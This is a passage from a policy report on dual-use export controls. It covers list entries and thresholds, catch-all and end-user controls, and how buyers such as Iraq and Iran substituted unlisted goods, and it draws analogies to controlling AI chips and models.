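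Both groups exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Under their lists, approval of a machine also covers the minimum know-how the same customer needs to install, operate and repair it. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) reproduces a 2019 amendment that extended this principle to software on the nuclear dual-use list. Suppliers may also send fixes for faults if the fixes do not improve the item's performance.

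### Controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods

An exporter could evade controls on listed parts by shipping them inside an unlisted item. The nuclear dual-use list and the Australia Group's chemical equipment list both have a note to prevent this. An uncontrolled item comes under control if a listed component is its "principal element" and could feasibly be removed or used for another purpose. To decide what counts as the principal element, governments weigh the quantity and value of the controlled parts, the technological know-how involved, and any special circumstances.

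Suppose a textile machine costs €200,000 and contains one listed frequency changer worth €3,000. The frequency changer is probably not the principal element, and the customer plainly wants a textile machine. If a €40,000 cabinet contains ten of them and a cooling fan, they are more likely to be the principal element, even if the invoice describes the cabinet as ventilation equipment. The note sets no percentage for deciding cases between these two, which makes it harder to evade but reduces legal certainty. Officials have to make similar judgements about AI chips inside servers.

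A buyer may also acquire a controlled system piece by piece. In 2016 the Australia Group added certain doors, showers and sterilising equipment for high-containment laboratories to its controls because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained, a buyer could acquire them individually and assemble a working facility. The chemical list also covers a whole plant of any size if its designer intended it to produce a chemical warfare agent or a listed precursor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to a nuclear explosion in 1974, still had no agreed general definition of a component in 2019. Its text that year commits governments to "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts".

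### Software defined by what it can do

The Australia Group has controlled one kind of biological software since 2021. The entry covers software that is designed for the listed synthesizers and assemblers (machines that join strands together) and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a notice from the American trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, acknowledges that such software has substantial civilian benefits.

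Members discussed the control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and then adopted it by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. The United States published its version on 5 October, according to Visual Compliance (2021). The five months from meeting to publication were shorter than the ten months or more that recent changes took to reach European exporters.

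This is already a capability-based definition for software, with no threshold for the program's size, the computing power it needs or the cost of writing it. But such software is a much easier case than a general-purpose AI model. It has to be designed for a particular kind of machine, which limits the software covered before anyone considers what it can do. Its developer also intended the controlled function and probably describes it in the manual, so the exporter can usually classify the product without testing it. The word "functional" is harder to apply, because the entry does not explain how well a genetic element must work or who has to show that it does.

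The entry exempts a good deal of software. It does not apply to software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, or to software that its developer has released without restrictions on further distribution. A free program with the same abilities as a controlled one may therefore need no licence. This makes sense if a licence could no longer stop the software from spreading, but it also means that a developer can end the control on a program by publishing it.

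The Australia Group (2026) reported that participants discussed the benefits and risks of AI at their June meeting, as they had the year before. The biological equipment list of October 2025 has no separate entry for AI models, and the synthesizer software is the only software it specifically controls.

### Laboratory instruments and the data they produce

On 16 January 2025 the United States began controlling two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because of the data they could supply for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once, and related cell sorters, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis. It also covers certain mass spectrometers, which help identify molecules,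 if they are specially designed for "top-down" protein work, which examines proteins without first cutting them up.

The Bureau argued that countries of concern could use the instruments to produce large amounts of high-quality biological data and train AI systems on it. The military applications it cited included enhancing human performance, connecting brains to machines, making new materials and "possibly biological weapons". The link to harm is much less direct than for a frequency changer, because someone must collect the data, train a useful model on it and then turn the model's output into a working product. The same instruments are common in medical research, and the control would also affect work done without AI.

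The rule limits its effect on trade by requiring no licence for exports to a group of countries, mostly Wassenaar members, and an exception covers many other destinations. It also excludes instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices. Officials presume denial for China and some other destinations, and consider other applications case by case.

The Bureau expected about 1,170 more licence applications a year, taking around 580 hours in total. This is based on its estimate that each application takes half an hour to submit. It does not include the wait for an answer or the time spent deciding whether an instrument falls under the entry.

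The new entries cover the instruments and the know-how to develop or produce them, but not the data the instruments generate. A laboratory in a country that needs no licence can run the instrument and send the results elsewhere without breaching these entries. This weakens the AI justification, because the Bureau feared the data most and data are much easier to move than the machine.

The control appears to remain in force. WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) reported that most of the export rules issued in the last days of the Biden administration seemed to be unaffected by the new administration's regulatory freeze. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm review covering developments through June 2026, lists the rule and reports no withdrawal.

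### From 30 minutes to three hours

American controls on civil drones show how quickly a threshold can lose its purpose. The parameters included endurance, with some controls starting at 30 minutes of flight, and the ability to fly in strong gusts of wind. Both were plausible signs of military usefulness when ordinary drones flew briefly and in good weather.

The first change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed exporters to send commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence, citing "broad foreign availability". On 14 August it raised the 30-minute threshold to three hours and removed the wind condition. According to a law firm's summary, Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), the Bureau had concluded that many of the traditional parameters no longer made a meaningful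 security distinction. It also wanted to avoid giving foreign customers a reason to buy from America's competitors.

The sixfold increase was partly a political decision, since both rules carried out a June 2025 executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", that aimed to help the industry. Wider availability had made the old threshold ineffective, but that is not evidence that three hours is the correct new one.

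Drones that can fly 300 kilometres or carry certain thermal cameras remain under stricter controls, and sales of the newly released models to military users can still need a licence. Because of these controls, the Bureau could relax the endurance limit by a large amount without releasing every drone with less than three hours' endurance to every buyer.

### How performance entries go wrong

Tests based on design are hard to apply when a product has several uses. One test in the 2025 laboratory rule is a count of 26 detectors, which anyone with the specification can check. The same entry covers mass spectrometers specially designed for work on whole proteins, but gives no figure for resolution or any other measurement. If a manufacturer sells one instrument for work on both whole proteins and fragments, two competent exporters could disagree about whether it is covered.

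A numerical threshold does not help much if people measure performance differently. The Australia Group controls toxic gas monitors that can detect listed chemicals at concentrations below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) reports that members were not all assessing the monitors by the same criteria, so it was unclear whether instruments near the threshold were controlled. The members kept the figure and defined the detection limit as the lowest concentration that produces a signal more than three times the standard deviation of the readings from a blank sample.

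Ordinary commercial products can improve until they exceed a control threshold. This happened with common drones, and something similar happened with cameras. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Cameras Revised* reports that manufacturers outside the United States, including in China, now make the affected models widely available, so the old restrictions mainly harmed American companies.

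The control on centrifugal separators, which separate cells from liquid, changed in the opposite way. The original entry described reusable machines with features such as polished steel parts and steam sterilisation. Drug manufacturers then began using disposable systems that did the same job without those features, so the entry did not cover them. Members extended it to these systems in 2024. An entry that lists the features of current designs is easy to check, but a new design can fall outside it even when nobody is trying to evade the control.

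Sometimes the parameter does not match the reason for the control. In 2024, members agreed to control automated peptide synthesizers, which make chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The Bureau explained that newer machines could make longer chains, which raised the risk that someone would use them to produce listed toxins. Yet the threshold in the 2025 list is based on the amount a machine can make at once, with no minimum chain length. Amount is easier to determine because it can be worked out from the size of the reaction vessels, but the entry can apply to a large machine that makes only short chains.

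Entries can also overburden research. The Australia Group removed dengue virus from its list of pathogens in 2016 to make it easier to export samples, materials and know-how for vaccine work. The general exemption for basic scientific research would not reliably have covered these exports, because it applies only to work not primarily directed towards a practical aim. Vaccine development has a practical aim, so it can still need a licence despite its obvious public value.

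Research groups may need licences even when nothing leaves the country. Under American law, a university that shares controlled know-how with a foreign colleague on its own campus may have made what the rules call a "deemed export". Under the 2025 laboratory rule, a university can generally let a Chinese doctoral student operate a listed flow cytometer, because the technology entry covers developing and producing the instrument but not using it. If the student joins a project to build a better one, the university may need a licence before colleagues share unpublished designs with them.

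## Controlling by end use, end user and official notice

Catch-all controls apply to unlisted items because of their end use or end user. They have no control parameter or threshold, so they can cover an ordinary pump as easily as an advanced machine. But they depend on someone finding out about the buyer, and the main choices in writing them are who that should be and how sure that person must be before a licence is needed.

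### Iraq and the limits of lists

The United States began controlling unlisted goods for nuclear end uses in the early 1980s, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department export policy analyst. Officials had realised that even one of the world's broadest control systems did not stop weapons programmes from using common goods. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles, which showed that the problem went beyond nuclear weapons.

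President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990, about a month before the Gulf War began, and published implementing rules on 13 March 1991, as GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) records. UN inspectors uncovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme later that year. Part of the initiative lengthened the control lists, with worldwide controls on 50 chemicals. The more novel part, as the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* describes it, required a licence for any goods going to organisations that the government had publicly named as a proliferation concern.

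The failure came partly from gaps in the lists and partly from licensing officers who lacked, or did not use, information about buyers. The Wisconsin Project, a research group on nuclear arms control, examined 771 licences that the Commerce Department had approved for exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth $1.5 billion. US intelligence officials knew that some of the buyers were involved in nuclear weapons or missile work, and the Wisconsin Project contended that the department approved some sales without consulting other departments, although the rules required it. A longer list would not have stopped these sales, because they had already reached a licensing officer. Catch-all controls depend on the same information about buyers.

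There was also a commercial reason for the new approach. The United States processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, after it removed many items from control at the end of the Cold War. Nilsson presents catch-all controls as a way to balance this freer trade against the risk of proliferation. A government can keep its control list shorter if it can still stop an unlisted item from going to a known weapons programme.

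The Bush administration asked its allies to adopt stronger controls too, but common rules took more than a decade. The European Union included a catch-all in its first dual-use regulation, adopted in December 1994. The Australia Group added one to its guidelines in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement agreed a narrower version in 2003, for military end uses in countries under an arms embargo. In a history of nuclear trade controls, Stewart argues that the reforms after Iraq were too limited, and that governments preferred voluntary measures partly because their priority was securing the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

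### From a suspicion to a refusal

The process usually starts with what the exporter knows. An American company must apply for a licence if it "knows" that a buyer will use its product in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Nilsson explains that a company must also apply if it has reason to believe this. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts.

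Exporters look for warning signs called red flags. Nilsson's example is an order for a high-performance computer for a small bakery. Other common ones are a customer who declines routine installation and training, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder. The exporter has to ask about a red flag and may go ahead if the explanation is satisfactory, since a red flag does not by itself mean the sale needs a licence. There is no general duty to investigate if the exporter sees no red flags.

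When the rules were new, exporters told the government they did not know which buyers it was worried about. Officials responded partly by publishing names. The main list today is the Entity List, which sets a licence requirement for each organisation on it. Checking a name is much easier than judging a customer's intentions, but a listed organisation can order through an unlisted company.

The government can also notify a single company that it needs a licence, through what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The letter can cover one shipment or all sales of a particular item to a particular buyer. Officials need to show only an unacceptable risk that the item will be used to make weapons, not that the buyer intends to make them. They can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. If goods are already in transit when the notice arrives, the exporter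 must stop the transaction until it has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists nine provisions that allow such notices, and some concern military users, cameras or microprocessors instead of weapons of mass destruction. The letters can also cover items other than hardware, and the AI developer Anthropic received one about two of its models in June 2026.

The application then goes through the same review as one for a listed item. The Commerce Department refers it to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence agencies often take part. Reviewers ask whether the item suits the stated use, how much it could contribute to a weapons programme, and how likely the buyer is to divert it. They also consider both companies' licensing history and the importing country's non-proliferation record. They may approve the sale, so a letter is not formally a ban,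 but a company that receives one already knows the government has concerns.

### Article 4 and Part 744

The EU rule, Article 4 of the dual-use regulation, takes up about a page (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). The American rules fill Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which has separate sections for different weapons, countries and users.

| Situation | EU, Article 4 | US, Part 744 |
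|---|---|---|
| The exporter knows of a weapons use | It notifies the authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence | It must apply for a licence |
| The exporter only has grounds for suspicion | It has a duty only if national law adds one | It must apply if the grounds amount to reason to believe |
| The authority informs the exporter | It must apply for a licence | It must apply for a licence |
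| The buyer is on a published list | Article 4 has no list; sanctions laws name some buyers | The Entity List and other lists set requirements |
| The buyer has a military use | The rule covers countries under an arms embargo | The rule covers named countries, most broadly Russia and Belarus |

An EU exporter who knows of a weapons use must notify officials, who then decide whether the sale needs a licence. An American exporter must decide for itself and may face penalties if it is wrong. The European method gives the honest exporter more certainty, but its basic rule does not cover a company that has doubts without actual knowledge and has not been contacted by an official.

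Member states may close this gap with national laws that apply when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) lists seven states with such a law, Belgium with a partial one, and nineteen with none. Bulgaria, one of the nineteen, amended its law in 2024 to require a licence for unlisted items that meet the conditions of Article 4, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Sweden, also one of the nineteen, now requires a company with reason to suspect such a use to notify the licensing inspectorate, and failing to do so is a crime, the Swedish Government reports.

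The two systems also differ on military customers. The EU's military rule, in Article 4, covers an unlisted item only if the buyer will build it into listed military equipment, use it to produce or test such equipment, or process it in a factory that makes such equipment. The United Kingdom, which inherited the EU rule, has since extended its version to more kinds of users. For Russia and Belarus, the American military rule covers every item subject to the regulations. For China and four other countries, it covers only items listed in a supplement, so an exporter to a Chinese military user still has to check a list.

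Article 5 of the EU regulation applies the same method to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This is a useful precedent for AI because many of the items are software and the harm need not involve a weapon.

### Refusals and other suppliers

A refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. The Australia Group's no-undercut rule therefore requires a participant to consult the government that refused a sale before licensing an essentially identical one, though it does not need that government's agreement. Equipment sales are essentially identical if the items have similar specifications and performance and the recipient is the same.

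The rule does not apply to refusals under national catch-all controls, although the group encourages participants to share information about them. Undercutting is easiest in these cases. The second government will at least see an application for a listed item, but it may never learn that an unlisted one has been sold unless the first government warns it.

The European Union goes further among its own members. Article 4 extends the regulation's rules on reviewing other states' denials to unlisted items. A member state that requires a licence under Article 4 must tell the other members about the item and the end user, unless it considers the information too sensitive, and those members pass the information on to their customs authorities. But a member state still consults the state that issued a denial only when someone applies to it for a licence.

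UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extended the basic duty to countries outside these groups. It obliges every UN member to maintain effective export controls, including controls on end users, to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It does not include a control list or specify how much an exporter must know. It defines the materials to control by referring to existing treaties, arrangements and national lists, so it is a firmer basis for controlling listed goods than unlisted ones.

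### A pump ordered by a trading company

A hypothetical manufacturer in an EU country receives an order from a foreign trading company for twelve industrial pumps at €4,000 each. No list entry covers the pumps, and the destination is not under an arms embargo. The trading company says it will resell them to a municipal waterworks, gives the waterworks' name and address, and orders the usual spare parts. The manufacturer confirms that the waterworks exists and needs pumps of this size. The manufacturer can ship them without a licence.

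Now suppose the trading company will not name its customer, declines the spare parts and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder in a third country. These are red flags, but they do not show what the pumps are for. Under the basic EU rule, the manufacturer has no duty to notify anyone, though a careful company would ask the authority for advice. In Sweden, it would have to notify the inspectorate if it had reason to suspect a use covered by Article 4. An American exporter would need to resolve the red flags before exporting, because an investigator could later treat ignoring them as evidence of knowledge.

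If an engineer at the trading company then tells the manufacturer that the pumps are for a plant making chemical weapons, the manufacturer is aware of the use and must notify its authority, whichever EU member state it is in. The authority decides whether to require a licence and, if it does, whether to grant one.

A manufacturer can also need a licence when nothing in the order has changed. Suppose the order still names a waterworks and includes spare parts, but an intelligence service has learned that the trading company buys for a missile programme. The manufacturer needs a licence once the authority informs it, but can lawfully ship the pumps if no notice comes.

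The destination also matters. If it were under an arms embargo, a manufacturer that knew the pumps were for an ammunition production line would have to notify the authority. The military test would probably not cover the same pumps if the factory wanted them for its staff showers. A control list could not distinguish these cases because the pump is identical in all of them.

### How often governments use catch-all controls

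EU-wide figures are incomplete. In 2024, items that the European Commission classes as "other/non-listed" accounted for €3.2 billion, or 9 percent, of the value of individual authorisations. The figure for 2022 was €1.1 billion, or 6 percent, according to the Commission's earlier report, reproduced by EU Monitor. As the name suggests, this category may contain more than catch-all cases. Member states reported 813 denials in 2022 and 487 in 2024, but the totals do not separate listed from unlisted items. In EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)434* (2022), the Commission warns that reliable information on dual-use exports is hard to obtain and that not all member states collect all the data.

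Sweden publishes separate figures for listed and unlisted items. In 2025 it granted 846 licences for listed dual-use items and refused 18, or about 2 percent. Under the catch-all, which covers unlisted items, it granted six and refused two, according to the Swedish Government. That 25 percent refusal rate comes from only eight cases. It also does not show that unlisted goods are more dangerous, because they reach a licensing officer only after someone has become concerned about them, while most applications for listed items are routine.

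British figures suggest a much larger role for catch-all controls. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 508 refusals of individual licences for military and dual-use goods. Officials cited the military end-use catch-all in 194 of them, or 38 percent, and the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction in 34. A refusal can have several reasons, so the two figures may overlap. Both have fallen since 2023, when they were 447 and 77. These figures cover only refusals, so they do not show what share of catch-all applications officials turned down.

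These statistics omit sales that exporters abandon after seeing a red flag or speaking to an official, so catch-all controls may prevent more exports than the denials suggest. They also omit harmful sales that went ahead because nobody recognised them.

### Reach and uncertainty

The advantage of this method is that officials do not have to predict which specification will matter. According to the IT Law Wiki, the American initiative allowed the government to stop exports of computers to proliferators at any performance level. The same approach could work for AI chips. If officials know that a laboratory works for a weapons programme, they can stop a sale of even less powerful chips to it without deciding how much training compute is dangerous.

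An end-user control also changes how a buyer can avoid control. A buyer can get around a performance threshold by finding a product just below it. A less capable product doesn't help when the control applies to the buyer, but a different company name might. Exporters can't treat every intermediary as suspicious, because trading companies are common in ordinary commerce. How well the control works therefore depends on the information that connects the intermediary to the real customer.

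Governments and exporters each have part of that information. An intelligence service may know about a procurement network but not about a particular order, while a sales engineer may notice that an order makes no technical sense without knowing why. Official notices and the duty to report suspicions help them share what they know. Large exporters can pay for staff to screen customers, but a small manufacturer may have nobody with the time or training to do it. Nilsson acknowledged that catch-all controls had at times burdened both government and industry.

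The main weakness of these controls is legal uncertainty. Two competent people can examine the same product and disagree about whether it needs a licence because they know different things about the customer. An "is informed" letter settles the question for the company that receives it, but competitors can lawfully make the same sale until they receive their own letter, learn of the intended use or read a published rule. The letters are not normally public, so other exporters cannot learn from them which sales the government restricts.

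The method is easiest to apply to AI models when a developer sends the weights to an identifiable customer, because officials can examine that customer much as they would the buyer of a pump. It is of little use for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer has no order to check and usually cannot tell who the users are, so a government that wanted to restrict such a model would have to do so before publication, based on the model itself.

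## How buyers move to items the list does not cover

Control lists are public, so a buyer who expects a refusal can look for something the list leaves out. The supplier breaks no rule by selling it unless a catch-all control applies. Substitutes are usually slower, less accurate or more expensive than the listed item, so a control can still hinder a weapons programme after the buyer has found a way round it. How much it hinders the programme depends on how much worse the substitute is and whether buying it attracts attention.

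### Five forms of substitution

| Form | Example | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A version just below the threshold | A machine with a rated speed slightly under the controlled one | Orders bunch just under the threshold, or the customer asks about upgrades |
| A different item with the same function | An unlisted material in place of a listed one | The choice is odd or expensive for the stated purpose |
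| Home production | A state makes its own parts | Orders for finished parts fall while orders for raw materials rise |
| An uncontrolled intermediary | A trading company in a third country orders the item and sends it on | The named recipient has no use for the item |
| A service in place of a good | A laboratory orders finished DNA and does not buy a synthesizer | The customer's orders do not fit its stated work |

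Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. Manufacturers often design products to fall just under a threshold because their customers dislike paperwork, so a cluster of sales at that level may only show that firms want to avoid licensing. Different people also see different signs. A sales engineer hears the question about upgrades, a customs statistician can see the shift towards raw materials, and only the service provider has the usage records.

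Buyers can also replace a service with a good. Companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for, so some buyers have a reason to prefer their own machine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that benchtop synthesizers bypass the providers' checks on sequences and customers, and their monitoring across orders. A 2023 US executive order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers as well, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). A government that controls only the machine or only the service leaves the other route open.

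AI developers have similar options, including reduced-performance chips, clusters of weaker computers, and distillation (training a new model on the output of an existing one).

### Iraq's search for precursors

In the early 1980s Iraq could not make precursors or chemical process equipment, so its chemical weapons programme depended on foreign suppliers, according to a United Nations (2006) report by weapons inspectors. By the end of 1984 the programme had produced hundreds of tons of warfare agents. The Australia Group first met in June 1985, so its controls came too late to stop Iraq from setting up production.

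Export controls still had an effect. A United Nations (2005) report on Iraqi procurement, citing Iraq's own acknowledgement, describes shortages of chemical precursors and production equipment in the late 1980s. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body for Iraq, attributed these shortages largely to the new export controls. Iraq's biological programme also failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated weapons plant.

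Iraq then turned to making its own precursors. A declassified assessment from August 1990, published on the Black Vault website, predicted that Iraqi plants would supply nearly all the precursors for large-scale nerve agent production by 1993. It estimated that with these plants Iraq might make about 4,000 tons of agent a year, twice its output at the end of the war with Iran. Pesticide production at the same sites would make them look legitimate. In a policy paper written after that war, Carus called supply controls on Iraq's chemical weapons "increasingly irrelevant".

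These judgements are compatible with the inspectors' findings. Shortages give a state a reason to build its own plants, and the controls delay the state until those plants are running. Nobody knows whether Iraq would have met the 1993 forecast, because the Gulf War intervened. The forecast also predates the UN inspections, so its figures are outside estimates.

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had begun another round of domestic chemical projects in 1995 and 1996, many of them unrelated to weapons. Iraq also had an effective system for buying goods that sanctions prohibited. The group reported that Yemen became a transit country for these purchases, as Syria and Turkey had been earlier, but it found no evidence that Iraq used the system to buy precursors in bulk.

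### A common solvent sent to Syria

Isopropanol is a solvent and disinfectant with many industrial uses, but it can also be used to make sarin. It is not in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and a worldwide control would burden much ordinary trade. The European Union therefore controlled it only for Syria. From September 2013, exporters needed a licence to send it there at a concentration of 95 percent or more, according to Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018).

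Belgian customs prosecuted three companies, a chemical trader and two handling agents, for shipping isopropanol and three other chemicals to Syria without a licence. The exports took place from May 2014 to December 2016, according to WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018). Press reports put the isopropanol at 168 tonnes, but that figure included deliveries to Lebanon, according to Middle East Eye.

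The exporters passed off a listed chemical as uncontrolled, so the buyers did not have to find an unlisted one. VRT NWS's *How did Belgian companies flout embargo against Syria?* reports that Belgium's interior minister told lawmakers that customs may have been misled by false declarations that the goods needed no licence. Officials noticed the exports only after the chemicals had reached Syria, according to VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*. Yet the trade was visible in public statistics, and journalists found it through a UN database.

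In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted the companies and two managers. The largest fine was €500,000, but the company had to pay only €100,000 of it, according to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019). One manager received a 12-month prison sentence and the other a suspended four-month sentence.

A better definition would not have prevented these shipments. The rule named the chemical, its concentration and the destination, and two competent people with a sample would have agreed that the rule applied. But exporters classify their own goods, and a customs officer who has only the declaration cannot tell whether it is true.

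### Iranian purchases below the thresholds

A UN Panel of Experts monitored the Security Council's sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. In the year covered by its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014), the panel investigated 30 cases of attempted dual-use purchases. Only three of the items were on the control lists. The others fell below the thresholds, and governments stopped them under catch-all controls because intelligence linked them to prohibited work.

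The Panel saw only shipments that a government had stopped and reported, so nine-tenths of Iran's purchases for these programmes were not necessarily below the thresholds. The Panel had no count of the shipments that got through, and when a supplier refuses to sell a listed item, there is no shipment to stop.

One case involved several hundred frequency changers with a maximum frequency of 400 hertz, below the 600 hertz at which the nuclear dual-use list starts to control them. Several experts told the Panel that upgrading some of them would not be technically difficult, while the manufacturer said it was impossible. An exporter could not have settled that disagreement from the data sheet.

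Another case involved both a below-threshold product and an intermediary. Spanish officials refused licences for some machine tools, but in April 2010 seven machines left Spain for an alleged front company in Turkey, which was buying for a firm in Tehran. The nuclear list covers such tools if they can coordinate two or more rotating axes. The exported machines had one, but the company said new software could raise that to three.

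In December 2010, South Korean authorities stopped a different kind of substitute, a wire mesh on its way from China to Turkey. The mesh lacked some of the features in the nuclear list's entry. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) agreed that it was unlisted but concluded that, with further work, it could contribute to Iran's prohibited activities.

The paperwork in the 2014 cases often named a recipient who was unlikely to be the user. The documented recipients included eight named individuals, five trading companies and three freight forwarders. A procurement network for Iran's Arak reactor had written instructions to describe the project's owner as a "Chemical and petrochemical company". This was a good cover because the petrochemical industry buys large numbers of similar valves. Some stated uses were less plausible, such as carbon fibre to reinforce concrete, for which builders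 more commonly use glass fibre because it is cheaper.

The UN Panel of Experts also inspected more shipments of raw materials than in earlier years, as one would expect when a state moves to domestic production. Iran was displaying valves and centrifuge parts that it had made itself, though the Panel could not judge their quality.

In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts found that sanctions were slowing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and had forced Iran to change how it bought below-threshold goods. By 2014 Iran's buyers had learned to reduce the effect of the controls, and governments were finding it harder to connect such goods to a prohibited user. The issue is current again. The United Kingdom told the Security Council that the sanctions came back into force on 28 September 2025, though Russia and China dispute this.

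### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Controls on gas centrifuges are among the oldest in the nuclear field. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* describes how the United States opposed a Brazilian purchase of West German centrifuges in 1954 and agreed with its allies in 1960 to keep the technology secret. Around that time, an American contractor warned that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult to build", according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

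In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (*International Security*, 2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He reasons that the basic machine has not changed since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere. He told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

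His evidence comes from the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and formerly secret British and American government studies. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives a slightly different count of 13 states out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help.

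The history is strong evidence that controls cannot stop a capable state, but weaker evidence about poorly organised ones, because the successful countries include Italy and Sweden, which had advanced engineering industries. Kemp acknowledged to MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse. He also accepts that controls limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges. He does not want to abolish controls, but he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek nuclear weapons.

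Defenders reply that controls delay weapons programmes. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes that a state without foreign suppliers has to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that arise. Controls also add a financial cost, which is easier to quantify but less of an obstacle. Exportcontrols.info reports that A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, said front companies charged commissions of 15 to 25 percent. On a €1 million order that is at most €250,000, which a government that wants a nuclear weapon will pay.

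The argument from detection is better. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* examines the network through which Khan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Its centrifuges used the same parts, so Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They followed one consignment from the factory to the ship *BBC China*, whose interception in 2003 helped expose the network. Governments then strengthened their export controls.

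Montgomery also cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design, based on stolen European plans, took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown programmes averaged two. He uses the figures to show that acquiring foreign technology can slow a programme down. The figures support Kemp too, because two years is a short time in which to complete a programme without foreign suppliers. Intelligence agencies cannot detect such a programme by tracking foreign orders, because there are none. Controls are therefore most effective against states that depend on imports, and fewer states depend on them as ordinary industry improves.

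The same reasoning applies to AI when the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of performance. If ordinary developers' tools keep improving, more of these developers will reach that level without the controlled item, even if the control works as intended.

### How governments close the gap

When officials discover a substitute, they can add it to the control list, lower the threshold or use a catch-all control. A new entry works best for an item with few legitimate buyers. If the item is as common as isopropanol, governments can limit the entry to one destination, as the European Union did. Lowering a threshold restricts more ordinary trade, and buyers may switch to items below the new threshold, so it works only if those items are of little use to a weapons programme.

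Catch-all controls need no amendment, so officials can use them as soon as they learn of a suspicious order. Resolution 1929, the Security Council's 2010 resolution on Iran, combined a catch-all with lists by covering the items on the nuclear lists and any others that a state determined could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work. But it cited particular editions of those lists. A law that does this goes out of date whenever the lists change, and in 2011 the UN Panel of Experts had to recommend that the Council update the references.

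*A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers tend to react to new procurement methods when they should anticipate them. The chemical schedules show how slow that reaction can be.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian intelligence officer and his daughter. The Convention's schedules did not list Novichok agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. On 27 November 2019, almost 21 months after the attack, the member states approved additions based on both proposals. The additions took effect about six months later, on 7 June 2020.

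Article II covered the agent from the start, but until June 2020 the strict rules on declaring and transferring Schedule 1 chemicals did not.

This amendment was fast by the Convention's standards because a public attack had given governments a strong reason to act. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, had disclosed the existence of the Novichok programme in 1992, and the delay from then was 28 years. Governments may have hesitated partly because an entry has to identify the chemical, which also draws attention to it. Even 27 months is a long time in AI, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls quickly.

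### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Commercial DNA providers compare each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and someone reviews any order whose match exceeds a set level. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that providers also check who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible. The sequence check is a list-based control whose control parameter is similarity to a listed sequence.

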